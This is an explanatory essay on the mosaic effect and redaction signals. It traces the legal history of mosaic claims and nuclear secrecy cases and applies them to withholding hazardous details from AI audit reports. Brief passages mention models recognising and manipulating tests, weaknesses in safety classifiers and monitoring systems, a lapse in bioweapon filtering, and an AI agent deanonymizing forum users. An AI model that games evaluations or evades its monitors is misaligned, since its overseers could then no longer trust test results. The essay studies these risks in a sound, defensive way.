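# The mosaic effect and redaction as a signal: withholding hazardous details from AI audit reports

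## What are the mosaic effect and the redaction signal?

The mosaic effect and the redaction signal are two ways readers learn something that a publisher meant to keep back. In the mosaic effect, readers combine facts that are harmless on their own. In the redaction signal, they notice where a publisher has removed text and draw conclusions from the gap. Governments, statistical offices and scientific journals have struggled with both. The companies that build advanced AI systems and the outside groups that test them now have the same problem, because they publish reports on how dangerous those systems are, and some of their findings would help someone who wanted to do harm.

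Redaction means removing part of a document before release, usually leaving a mark where the text was. For example, a tenant might black out the account number on a bank statement before sending it to a landlord. The landlord can see the black bar, so they know something is missing and can ask about it.

The mosaic effect occurs when separately harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive in combination. For example, a family posts a picture of its new front door, house number included, and a week later one of them posts a picture from an airport departure lounge. Either picture alone is of little use to a burglar, but together they suggest which house may be empty. Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) reported that the US federal chief information officer, Vivek Kundra, named the mosaic effect as one obstacle to putting more government datasets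 online, and that the National Security Council weighed in whenever his office released sensitive ones. Governments have also cited the mosaic effect in court to keep documents secret.

The mosaic effect is hard to guard against because the danger comes from combining documents, so a reviewer who assesses each one correctly can still miss it. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Exploring the mosaic effect on HDX datasets* describes this problem. The HDX platform held almost 20,000 public datasets, and its staff assessed the disclosure risk of individual ones. But someone could link ordinary variables, such as age and gender, from different surveys to work out who the members of an ethnic minority were and where they lived. Nobody can simply forbid linking, because a good deal of legitimate research relies on it.

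The redaction signal is what a reader learns from the existence, place, length or label of a redaction, without seeing the hidden text. If a personnel file has a blacked-out line under "Disciplinary action", the reader can be fairly sure that there was some, since nobody would have a reason to redact a clean record. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the maker of the Claude models assesses the catastrophic risks its systems pose. One entry in the report's table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and it sits between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its position is only weak evidence that the hidden appendix concerns security too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for such reports, allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property and personal privacy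 as well as for public safety, and a bare mark doesn't show which reason applied.

Denying access to a model can send a similar signal, even when no text is hidden. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often has confidential access to unreleased ones. The staff guidance in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake to make, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If an evaluator denies working on every model but one, listeners may infer that it is working on the remaining one.

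### How true information can do harm

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The simplest case is a data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without specifics. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, because they can work out the details.

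Demonstrating that something is possible can help a would-be imitator in the same way. Even if the demonstration reveals nothing about the method, the imitator then faces a much smaller risk that years of work will lead nowhere.

Of the hazards Bostrom describes, the attention hazard matters most for redaction. The facts may already be public, but drawing attention to them causes harm. There are countless ways to do damage and most of them are poor, so anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens an adversary's search. Bostrom notes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a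 bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogues these mechanisms but expressly leaves open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. His typology therefore gives a reason to think that a pointer could help an adversary, but no estimate of how much any particular pointer has helped.

### What goes into an AI audit report

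An AI audit report is any published assessment of an AI system's risks, by its developer or an outsider. Developers publish system cards (also called model cards or model reports) when they release a model, and some also publish risk reports that cover the company's systems as a whole. Outsiders publish their own evaluations of AI systems and reviews of developers' reports. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organizations that use it.

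Some parts of such a report could help an adversary much more than others. Verdicts contain the least technical detail. Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In its February report, Anthropic judged the risk from this kind of weapons production "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. These verdicts don't help anyone build a weapon. But a verdict that a model *has* crossed a threshold would be a proof of possibility in Bostrom's sense, and it would name the product.

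An attacker can learn a little more from test scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names four sets of cybersecurity tests and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. An overall score mainly helps an attacker choose a model. A breakdown by topic is more sensitive because it shows where the model is strong.

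Another kind of detail is elicitation, meaning the methods testers use to draw out a capability. These include the wording of prompts, extra training, access to tools, and "scaffolding", which is software that organizes a model's work on a long task. Readers need to know the methods to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a halfhearted attempt. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for a detailed account of them in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. In one of their invented examples of good reporting, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers add scaffolding, raise the resource limit and keep the best of five attempts. A safety researcher would learn from this result that the 47.3% score understated the model's capability, but an adversary would also learn which kinds of effort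 improve its performance.

Descriptions of weak safeguards are probably the most directly usable part. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes ways around a model's protections, and the weaknesses of its safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), among the information that could help adversaries if it leaked. Evaluators do find such weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page records that a staff member found several novel vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that a later three-week exercise at OpenAI also found a number of them. This hazard, at least, mostly ends once the developer fixes the vulnerability.

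Incident accounts describe past events. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew attention to an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, that Anthropic had disclosed in its August risk report. Attackers can no longer use a gap that has been closed, though an account of how it opened might suggest where to look for others. The public also has an unusually strong claim to know about incidents, because they test a company's assurances in a way that benchmarks cannot.

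Any review that goes through the parts one at a time, as this one does, can miss what they reveal together. A reader who combines a topic breakdown with a description of the tools and a sample question may be able to narrow down which dangerous task the model can do and how testers got it to do it. The report would then reveal a hazardous capability detail (information in an AI audit that would help someone cause serious harm) even though no single sentence contains it.

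The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts information about biological tests by audience in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public gets the research question, the general methods, the high-level findings and the results on public benchmarks. Trusted networks of experts, governments and other developers also get detailed methods and fully specified threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how). Specific vulnerabilities and training data stay with the few parties responsible for dealing with them. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods made public, but there was no consensus. The brief puts these methods in the middle tier and suggests that developers might publish the hours spent on elicitation or the general principles.

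The brief records expert and company opinion. It describes itself as preliminary and includes no measurements of harm from past disclosures, and the member firms have commercial as well as safety reasons to favor confidentiality. Asterisks mark cases where the right audience can depend on the result. For instance, naming the model tested is good practice unless the test reveals an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the brief says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private once a model has crossed a threshold.

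Each of those rules is sensible alone, but together they can reveal a dangerous finding. If developers write fully about models that turned out safe and sparingly about models that did not, a reader who knows this practice can take a sparse report as evidence of danger, even if it has no visible redactions.

### Who reads it

The public mostly wants to know whether a system is safe and whether to believe the people who say it is. Most people won't check the statistics themselves, but they benefit indirectly when others do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) argues for publication partly for this reason, since published results give evidence for safety claims and let third parties scrutinize the methods.

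A safety researcher is one of those third parties, and needs far more. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often omit basic methodological details, which limits how informative and credible their claims are. Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" when the cuts remove information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

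A capable adversary needs much less information than a researcher does, because the researcher has to establish that a claim is true, while the adversary can act on a hunch and test it. A hint that a certain approach works is of little use to someone who couldn't carry it out, but it helps a skilled adversary who was already choosing among several approaches a lot. A patient adversary can also look for differences between one report and the previous one, or between rival companies' reports.

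The fourth reader is an AI system, which may search the text on someone's behalf or learn from it in training. Search can strengthen the mosaic effect, because the tedium of collecting scattered facts has always given them some protection, and software that can read thousands of documents removes much of it. In training, test questions that end up in a model's data can inflate its later scores, which evaluators call contamination. A model trained on descriptions of how evaluators test and monitor it might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic gives contamination and "evaluation awareness" their own headings in the February report, and warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It is unclear how much published audit reports contribute to these problems, compared with everything else a model is trained on.

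### The dilemma

A public report gives all of these readers the same text. Suppose an auditor finds that a particular model, when given a particular tool, can carry out one step toward a serious harm. The auditor will leave out the step but still has to write the rest of the report.

An auditor can withhold only the hazardous detail and publish everything else, including the scores, the tools and the other tasks in the test. Researchers can then check nearly all of the work. But the mosaic effect makes each extra fact a risk, because a reader could combine it with other facts to work out the missing detail, and the auditor cannot know which facts the reader already has or will find in later reports.

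The auditor could instead cut more and mark every cut. Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in a public risk report and aims to give a brief reason. This is fair to the reader, but it also shows where material was withheld, and more informative marks reveal more about it. In a sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice, the labels give the number of hidden steps and their approximate length in words. Honest readers and adversaries alike can judge from this how demanding the task was.

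The auditor could instead remove the details without marking the cut. This avoids showing adversaries where to look, but it also keeps other readers from knowing that something is missing. A safety researcher will reasonably assume the text is complete, and may conclude that the testers looked for the dangerous ability and did not find it.

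## Why have governments and courts accepted the mosaic argument, and what is wrong with it?

An auditor who cannot know which facts a reader already has may want to withhold even one that looks harmless. US agencies have used the same reasoning, called the mosaic argument, to defend withholding information in court since the 1970s, and judges have usually accepted it. In *The Mosaic Theory*, the lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) writes that insignificant facts can uncontroversially become significant in combination, but that using this to justify withholding information is controversial.

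### How judges came to accept it

The argument's best-known wording comes from a 1972 lawsuit over a former CIA employee's writing. Victor Marchetti had resigned in 1969 and later offered publishers an account of his experiences, and the government sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed on joining. A federal appeals court ruled that the CIA could review his work before publication, but could block only classified material that was not already public. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) also explained why judges should not review the classification itself. He wrote that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene, and that courts were poorly equipped to acquire that view.

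Haynsworth was arguing about who should decide, not about any particular fact in Marchetti's manuscript. Judge Craven, on the same panel, agreed with the result but not with this part of the reasoning. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and made the challenger prove otherwise, but he would not rule out review altogether. The later history of Marchetti's book gives Craven some support. The government first ordered 339 deletions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, and the CIA came down to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers. The agency was willing to give up half the cuts, though perhaps it still thought some of those necessary.

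Eight years after *Marchetti*, the argument helped keep specific records secret. Morton Halperin had requested the CIA's legal bills and its fee agreements with private lawyers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The CIA withheld the names and fees of lawyers who worked on covert activities. Judge Wilkey (1980), in *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency*, found the case for hiding the names very convincing, since a hostile service could trace a named lawyer's other contacts. The case for hiding the fees was that a trained analyst could infer the size and nature of an operation from the size of a legal bill. Wilkey conceded that the CIA's showing of harm was weaker here, but he accepted the claim because each item of intelligence, like "a piece of jigsaw puzzle", might help someone fit other pieces together.

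Wilkey accepted the jigsaw comparison in place of stronger evidence. He required only a plausible and reasonably detailed statement from the CIA, with no contrary evidence and no sign of bad faith. The CIA did not have to identify the other leads that an adversary would combine with a legal fee. Wilkey also reasonably did not demand proof of past harm, because a competent foreign service exploits a disclosure without anyone noticing. Halperin would have lost even without the jigsaw comparison, because the fees also fell under a second statute, which protects CIA salaries.

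The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the jigsaw passage with approval in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA program that from 1953 to 1966 paid for research into controlling human behavior. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, and some of the researchers secretly gave people dangerous drugs. When a lawyer and a physician requested the names, the CIA identified the 59 institutions that had consented to being named, but withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers. The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the law protects. It also allowed the CIA to withhold the institutions' names, because someone who knew the project well could often deduce the researcher from the institution.

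This was a fairly specific claim, since anyone can see which facts an observer would combine and what the observer would learn. But the Court went much further, holding that the director of the CIA may withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might lead to a source, and that his decisions deserve "great deference" because he knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. It added that even explaining why information must stay secret could conceivably inform a foreign agency. The same worry motivates replies that neither confirm nor deny that a record exists.

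The requesters pointed out that the CIA had already named most of the institutions, 59 in all. By the agency's own logic, this had put the researchers there at risk. The Court answered that a director may decide that a disclosure is worth the risk, and that later directors need not make the same choice. That may be legally correct, but it makes mosaic claims harder to check, because an agency that releases one piece does not have to explain why it withholds a similar one.

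Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the ruling was too broad. FOIA has a separate exemption for properly classified records, and courts can review whether the classification is proper. The CIA had declassified the list of researchers and refused to rely on that exemption, even after the trial court delayed its order so the agency could reclassify the names. Marshall thought the majority had rewarded the CIA for choosing the option with less oversight.

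### Wider use after 2001

According to a 2005 Yale Law Journal Note by the legal scholar David Pozen, the mosaic doctrine hardly changed and few people noticed it for years, until agencies began to assert it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Jaffer describes how it has been used to withhold records, to silence citizens who would otherwise have a right to speak, and to collect information that citizens would otherwise keep confidential.

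Much earlier, in 1982, FBI director William Webster published an article on how requesters could combine FOIA releases with other records, or with what they already knew, to expose informants and investigations. He described a test the bureau had run, called "Operation Mosaic".

Decades later, the FBI used the mosaic argument against Ryan Shapiro, a doctoral student who had filed dozens of requests about its domestic terrorism investigations. He wanted the "search slips" on which staff record how they looked for files. Lawfare reported that a district judge ruled in 2017 that the FBI could withhold these slips case by case, when they would let a savvy requester build a mosaic. The Justice Department's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017) quotes the judge's reference to a "staggering number" of requests about one of the bureau's priorities. The judge's reasoning is more concrete than that in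 *Halperin*, because the other requests are an identifiable source of further pieces.

Shapiro also asked for the FBI's records on the mosaic theory itself. A search slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but the bureau told him it had nothing for him, saying the files were either irrelevant or destroyed. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate and sent the case back. The FBI had also dismissed three files containing the phrase "Operation Mosaic", saying only that they "consisted of counterintelligence and organized crime information". Those were the two areas where Webster had thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The judges did not rule on whether the theory is sound, but they insisted that the FBI give the facts behind its conclusions, which courts have often not required of mosaic claims.

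### Classification by compilation

The US classification system has a narrower version of the argument. Under section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. For example, the food orders of several army bases might all be unclassified, but a table of them by date might show that troops are moving from one base to another. Without an additional relationship such as this movement, officials would have no grounds to classify the table, however long it was.

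As written, the normal standards for classification are fairly demanding. The government must own or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. The order forbids classification if there is significant doubt, or if the purpose is to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Under *Title 32* of the Code of Federal Regulations, staff who find that a compilation reveals something new must refer it to an official with classification authority. That official doesn't have to write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to justify the decision in writing if someone challenges it.

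A claim that the items add up would fail these rules if it didn't say what they reveal together. The rules also restrict only the assembled table and leave the separate food orders unclassified, whereas in *Halperin* Wilkey let the CIA withhold a single piece. Restricting only the table withholds less from the public, but it gives little protection if an outsider can collect the same orders again.

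The executive order would not apply to an outsider who did so, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Norway went further and prosecuted two outside researchers under its secrecy laws. In 1979, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Owen Wilkes of the Peace Research Institute Oslo published a report on intelligence listening stations in Norway. They had worked from open sources such as telephone directories, and from what they could see of the installations from outside. An Oslo court convicted both men in 1981, and Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions the following year. Both received suspended prison sentences.

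The prosecution's strongest point is that the list itself was valuable. Gleditsch and Wilkes had done the searching and decided which sites mattered, which would save a foreign service some work. But a foreign service could also search a telephone directory, and the individual pieces of information stayed public after the two researchers were convicted. The case also moved the mosaic argument from what a government must release to what citizens may do with material they already have.

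### The objections and the agencies' reply

In his Note, as Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* presents it, Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth. To refute a mosaic claim, a requester would have to show that no combination containing the item reveals anything sensitive, without having seen the item or knowing what a foreign service has collected. Since any fact could be part of some revealing combination, the argument could also cover almost any record, and an agency hiding a blunder can make the same argument as one protecting an informant. Pozen therefore wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent requires.

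The agencies reply that only someone who has the whole picture can judge a piece of it, and the Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Sims*. The argument has force because an intelligence officer may know that a dull detail would confirm something a foreign service already suspects, while a judge who sees only the disputed record could not tell. The officer might also be unable to explain this in open court without revealing the secret.

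However, whether a disclosure does harm depends on what the adversary knows, and the agency, which has only its own picture, has to estimate that. Its estimate will usually be better than a judge's, which is a good reason to give its opinion weight. That is a much weaker reason to let the agency withhold the estimate from the court, particularly since a judge can read a sensitive explanation in private.

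Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, graded the statements that agencies gave to courts when they withheld classified records under FOIA. When the submissions were substandard, courts still upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time, and the quality of the submissions made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. The study covers national security claims in general rather than mosaic claims, and it leaves out the kind of exemption that decided *Halperin* and *Sims*. Some of the badly explained secrets may also have been genuine. Still, the result suggests that agencies gain little in court by making their claims specific.

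Perlin also describes a case in which someone did check the government's decisions. The *Washington Post* had sued for records on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. Seven years into the litigation, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample of the withheld documents and questioned several of the decisions to withhold them. The Defense Department then reviewed the documents again and released many of them. One was the text of a published Associated Press news report, which the department had withheld even though it had the full context.

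### What a specific claim has to state

A reviewer can test a mosaic claim if whoever makes it states which other pieces matter, who holds them, what they reveal together and how much the withheld piece adds. The CIA's claim about the MKULTRA institutions comes close to this. It was that an observer familiar with a project could use the institution's name to identify a researcher. The claim about legal fees was that they could help reveal the size and nature of an operation, but Wilkey described the other pieces only as "other small leads".

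Some of these details would be dangerous to publish, so the full statement may have to go to a judge or another trusted reviewer. Sometimes the holder of a secret will be right to worry but unable to name the missing pieces, because they have not appeared yet. Requiring specifics will therefore sometimes force the release of a fact that later matters. But accepting the claim without specifics would justify withholding nearly everything, so a holder who fears future pieces should at least say what kind they would be and who is likely to produce them.

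The last element, how much the piece adds, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an auditor has tested a model on forty tasks, found one alarming result, and wants to withhold the name of the software tool that the model used in that task. A knowledgeable reader who had the name could combine it with the published list of tasks and the tool's public manual to narrow the alarming task down to two of the forty. Withholding the name achieves almost nothing if the rest of the report already narrows the task down to three, but it matters a great deal if the rest leaves thirty candidates. The auditor could test this by giving the report to two groups of trusted experts, one with the tool's name and one without, and comparing how often each group picks the right task.

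## Can harmless technical facts be assembled into dangerous knowledge?

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, tested whether a few physicists new to the field could design one using only public information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment. France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and analysts worried about the unknown number of "Nth countries" that might follow.

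### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory chose capable people who knew little about bombs. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just earned doctorates in physics when they started half time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes a conversation about what they knew beforehand. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of one of the two basic ways to set off an atomic bomb.

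The designers could use any unclassified source, provided they kept a record of it. A committee of laboratory staff stood in for the engineers and experimenters that a real country would employ. All exchanges with the committee were in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, Frank later said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

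The laboratory had planned for one year, but the designers, working part time, took about two and a half years and put in three person-years of work. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, since nobody intended to build the device. After their last briefing, Frank told the designers that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work thought the designers were too confident in the size of the explosion they predicted, and the laboratory's own computer codes gave different results for some of their figures.

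The experiment succeeded, but this does not mean that anyone could have done the same. When an official asked whether any three physicists would have managed it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also knew that a bomb could work, which the scientists of the wartime bomb project could not be sure of.

When the Energy Department released the report decades later, it withheld the bibliography. Every source listed was unclassified, but the list would have saved the next reader much of the searching. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the department's redactions in the records, but finds it hard to dispute that weapons design information deserves special protection.

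The laboratory also may not have fully isolated the designers. They avoided classified documents, but they worked in a building full of people who knew the answers, and they wrote down every hint they noticed. Once, a department secretary rushed around collecting seminar notices that had gone out before being declassified. The designers concluded that the material named in the notice must be important to the laboratory. Dobson observed that none of the conversations they had written down would have counted as a possible leak if the speaker had been an outsider who knew nothing about weapons.

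### How a magazine found the hydrogen bomb secret

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, relied on hints of this kind. In 1978 he set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works, partly so that he could show audiences a model of one. He had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. By his own account (Morland, 2005), he read encyclopedia articles and interviewed five prominent figures in the field, none of whom both knew the secret and wanted to help. He also took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made or assembled the parts, and says he learned everything about the factories except what they made.

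Morland's breakthrough came from a conversation in Los Alamos, where he showed an encyclopedia drawing to a veteran of the wartime bomb project and asked him to add detail. The man pointed to a gap and said what the designers would need to put there. Morland then saw how to combine that drawing with one from a different encyclopedia. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. The students could have looked at the same encyclopedias, but Morland also had a knowledgeable person's reaction to a specific guess, which the Livermore committee had tried to keep from its designers.

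*The Progressive*, the magazine that had commissioned the article, sent the Energy Department a copy in February 1979 and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was secret, and the government sued when the editors decided to publish anyway. The suit relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which goes further than the executive order on classification. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *H-bomb headaches* that the act treats all information about nuclear weapons as secret from birth unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out.

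The government also argued from the mosaic effect, claiming that it could censor information from public sources if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that would do immediate and irreparable harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted an injunction in March, the first of its kind that he knew of in American history. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he did not have to rely on the mosaic argument alone. But he added that even where the facts were public, the court should consider the skill involved in recognizing which ones were relevant and making the right guesses.

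Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. In the late 1930s, French physicists left an elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. An error like this can delay competent people by a year, so a correct outline helps them even when they must do all the practical work themselves. Warren also reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

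### What the government gave away by objecting

Until the lawsuit, Morland's design was a journalist's guess. In April 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had tacitly confirmed in the lawsuit that the design was largely right, which nobody could have established from unclassified sources. The Energy Department classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

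In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because other publications had printed similar ideas and a researcher had found a detailed weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. Warren refused. He considered the press articles speculative and disjointed, and he held that declassifying the library's documents by mistake had not legally made them public. He quoted a ruling from a later round of the dispute over Victor Marchetti's CIA book, which said that a reporter's guess that something is so is quite different from confirmation by an official in a position to know.

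This distinction is sound, but it reveals a problem with Warren's own opinion. The published text named the three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret and described Morland's account as accurate and comprehensive. A foreign scientist with many speculative articles could now use the court's opinion to judge which were correct.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which preceded the Energy Department, had understood this risk much earlier. In 1950 *Scientific American* published an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, and the commission did not censor it. The commission then made the magazine delete equally basic statements from an article by Hans Bethe, who was closely involved in secret research. Wellerstein attributes the difference to the risk that an adversary could read Bethe's words as evidence of what the weapons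 scientists had found or failed to find. The commission's concern was reasonable, but the deletions brought the magazine a great deal of publicity.

Morland and the editors had refused security clearances, so their lawyers could not tell them what happened in the closed hearings. After the case ended, though, Morland read redacted versions of the secret filings and learned that he had misunderstood the role of one component and misdescribed a key process. He had already collected other corrections from a magazine article, an anonymous letter and the report from the Los Alamos library. *The Progressive* printed a full page of corrections one month after the original article appeared. A press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes a warning from the government's lawyers that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than Morland's article.

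Those errors also complicate Warren's description of the article as accurate. Official opposition led readers to trust the whole design, including the details Morland got wrong. When officials object to a long passage, readers learn that something in it matters but not which parts are true.

The government dropped the case in September 1979, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from Chuck Hansen setting out his own ideas about the bomb. Hansen was a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government's lawyers said the secret was out and the injunction no longer served a purpose. According to Morland, Hansen's letter had obvious errors and explained the central idea only vaguely, and in June the government had dismissed other vague accounts as meaningless. Wellerstein thinks the government was looking for a way out before an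 appeals court ruled against it. Because the case was dropped, no higher court decided whether the government may suppress a dangerous combination of public facts, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

### Is knowledge on paper the hard part?

Some scholars doubt that written information matters much to a weapons program. They point to tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. A baker can copy out a bread recipe, which is explicit knowledge, for a friend, but the friend has to learn by baking how dough feels when it has risen enough. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies this distinction to the question of where a new nuclear state would find its workforce.

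MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from historical records and designers' recollections that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They suggest that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented, even if the documents remained in the archives. They recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

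Materials and money are obstacles too. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a country would need, including nuclear material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist and institutions that can run a huge construction project. A typical estimate in the Livermore report for plants to produce the nuclear material was $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred.

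The Nth Country Experiment is only a partial reply to the skeptics. Under its rules, the designers were to assume that they could have any material made into any shape, so the experiment did not test fabrication, where the skeptics expect most of the trouble. It does show that able physicists could design a bomb without a teacher who had designed one before. But the three men already had years of laboratory training, and much of what they had learned from it was presumably tacit.

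*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested practical skill directly. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped biology laboratory. Their tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers. The researchers set goals but did not teach participants how to reach them.

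Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the other group reached that step. That is weaker evidence than a difference in completed tasks, but it fits Warren's idea that good information helps people get past early dead ends. Both groups said that YouTube had been their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they mostly needed to watch someone do the work.

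Novices gained much more from AI when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Their average score on a test of virology knowledge rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The contrast with the laboratory experiment is roughly what the tacit knowledge argument predicts, although that experiment used models that are now more than a year old.

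The value of a detail leaked through an AI audit report depends heavily on the kind of harm involved. A reader who learns which step in a biological process a model can explain still has to carry out that step and the rest of the process. The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks. Someone who learns how a model broke into a test system needs no specialized equipment or manual skill, and can ask another model to do much of the practical work.

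### Does AI make assembly cheaper?

Warren credited Morland with the expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Morland spent about a year on the problem, traveled around the country and needed some luck. Software can already do the tedious collecting, so the danger depends largely on whether AI can also tell which facts are relevant.

An early experiment showed that a model can combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on short documents that gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, even though the researchers included none of the distances in their questions and did not let the model reason in writing first. In another of the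 five similar tasks they tried, a model was trained on only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function and then wrote out its definition.

The results were unreliable, especially with the smaller model and more complicated patterns. The training documents also made inference far easier than real fragments would, because they were numerous, uniformly formatted and all about the same hidden fact. An audit report might contribute three or four relevant sentences to a training set of trillions of words. The experiment shows that a model can draw inferences across documents, but not that it would work out a hazardous capability detail from a handful of reports.

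A model with a search engine can find and combine fragments that it did not absorb in training. The clearest measurements come from experiments on identifying people, where researchers can check the answers. *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed the names, links and other direct identifiers and gave what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people, or 67%. It could decline to answer, and about 90% of the names it did give were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that might take a human investigator hours.

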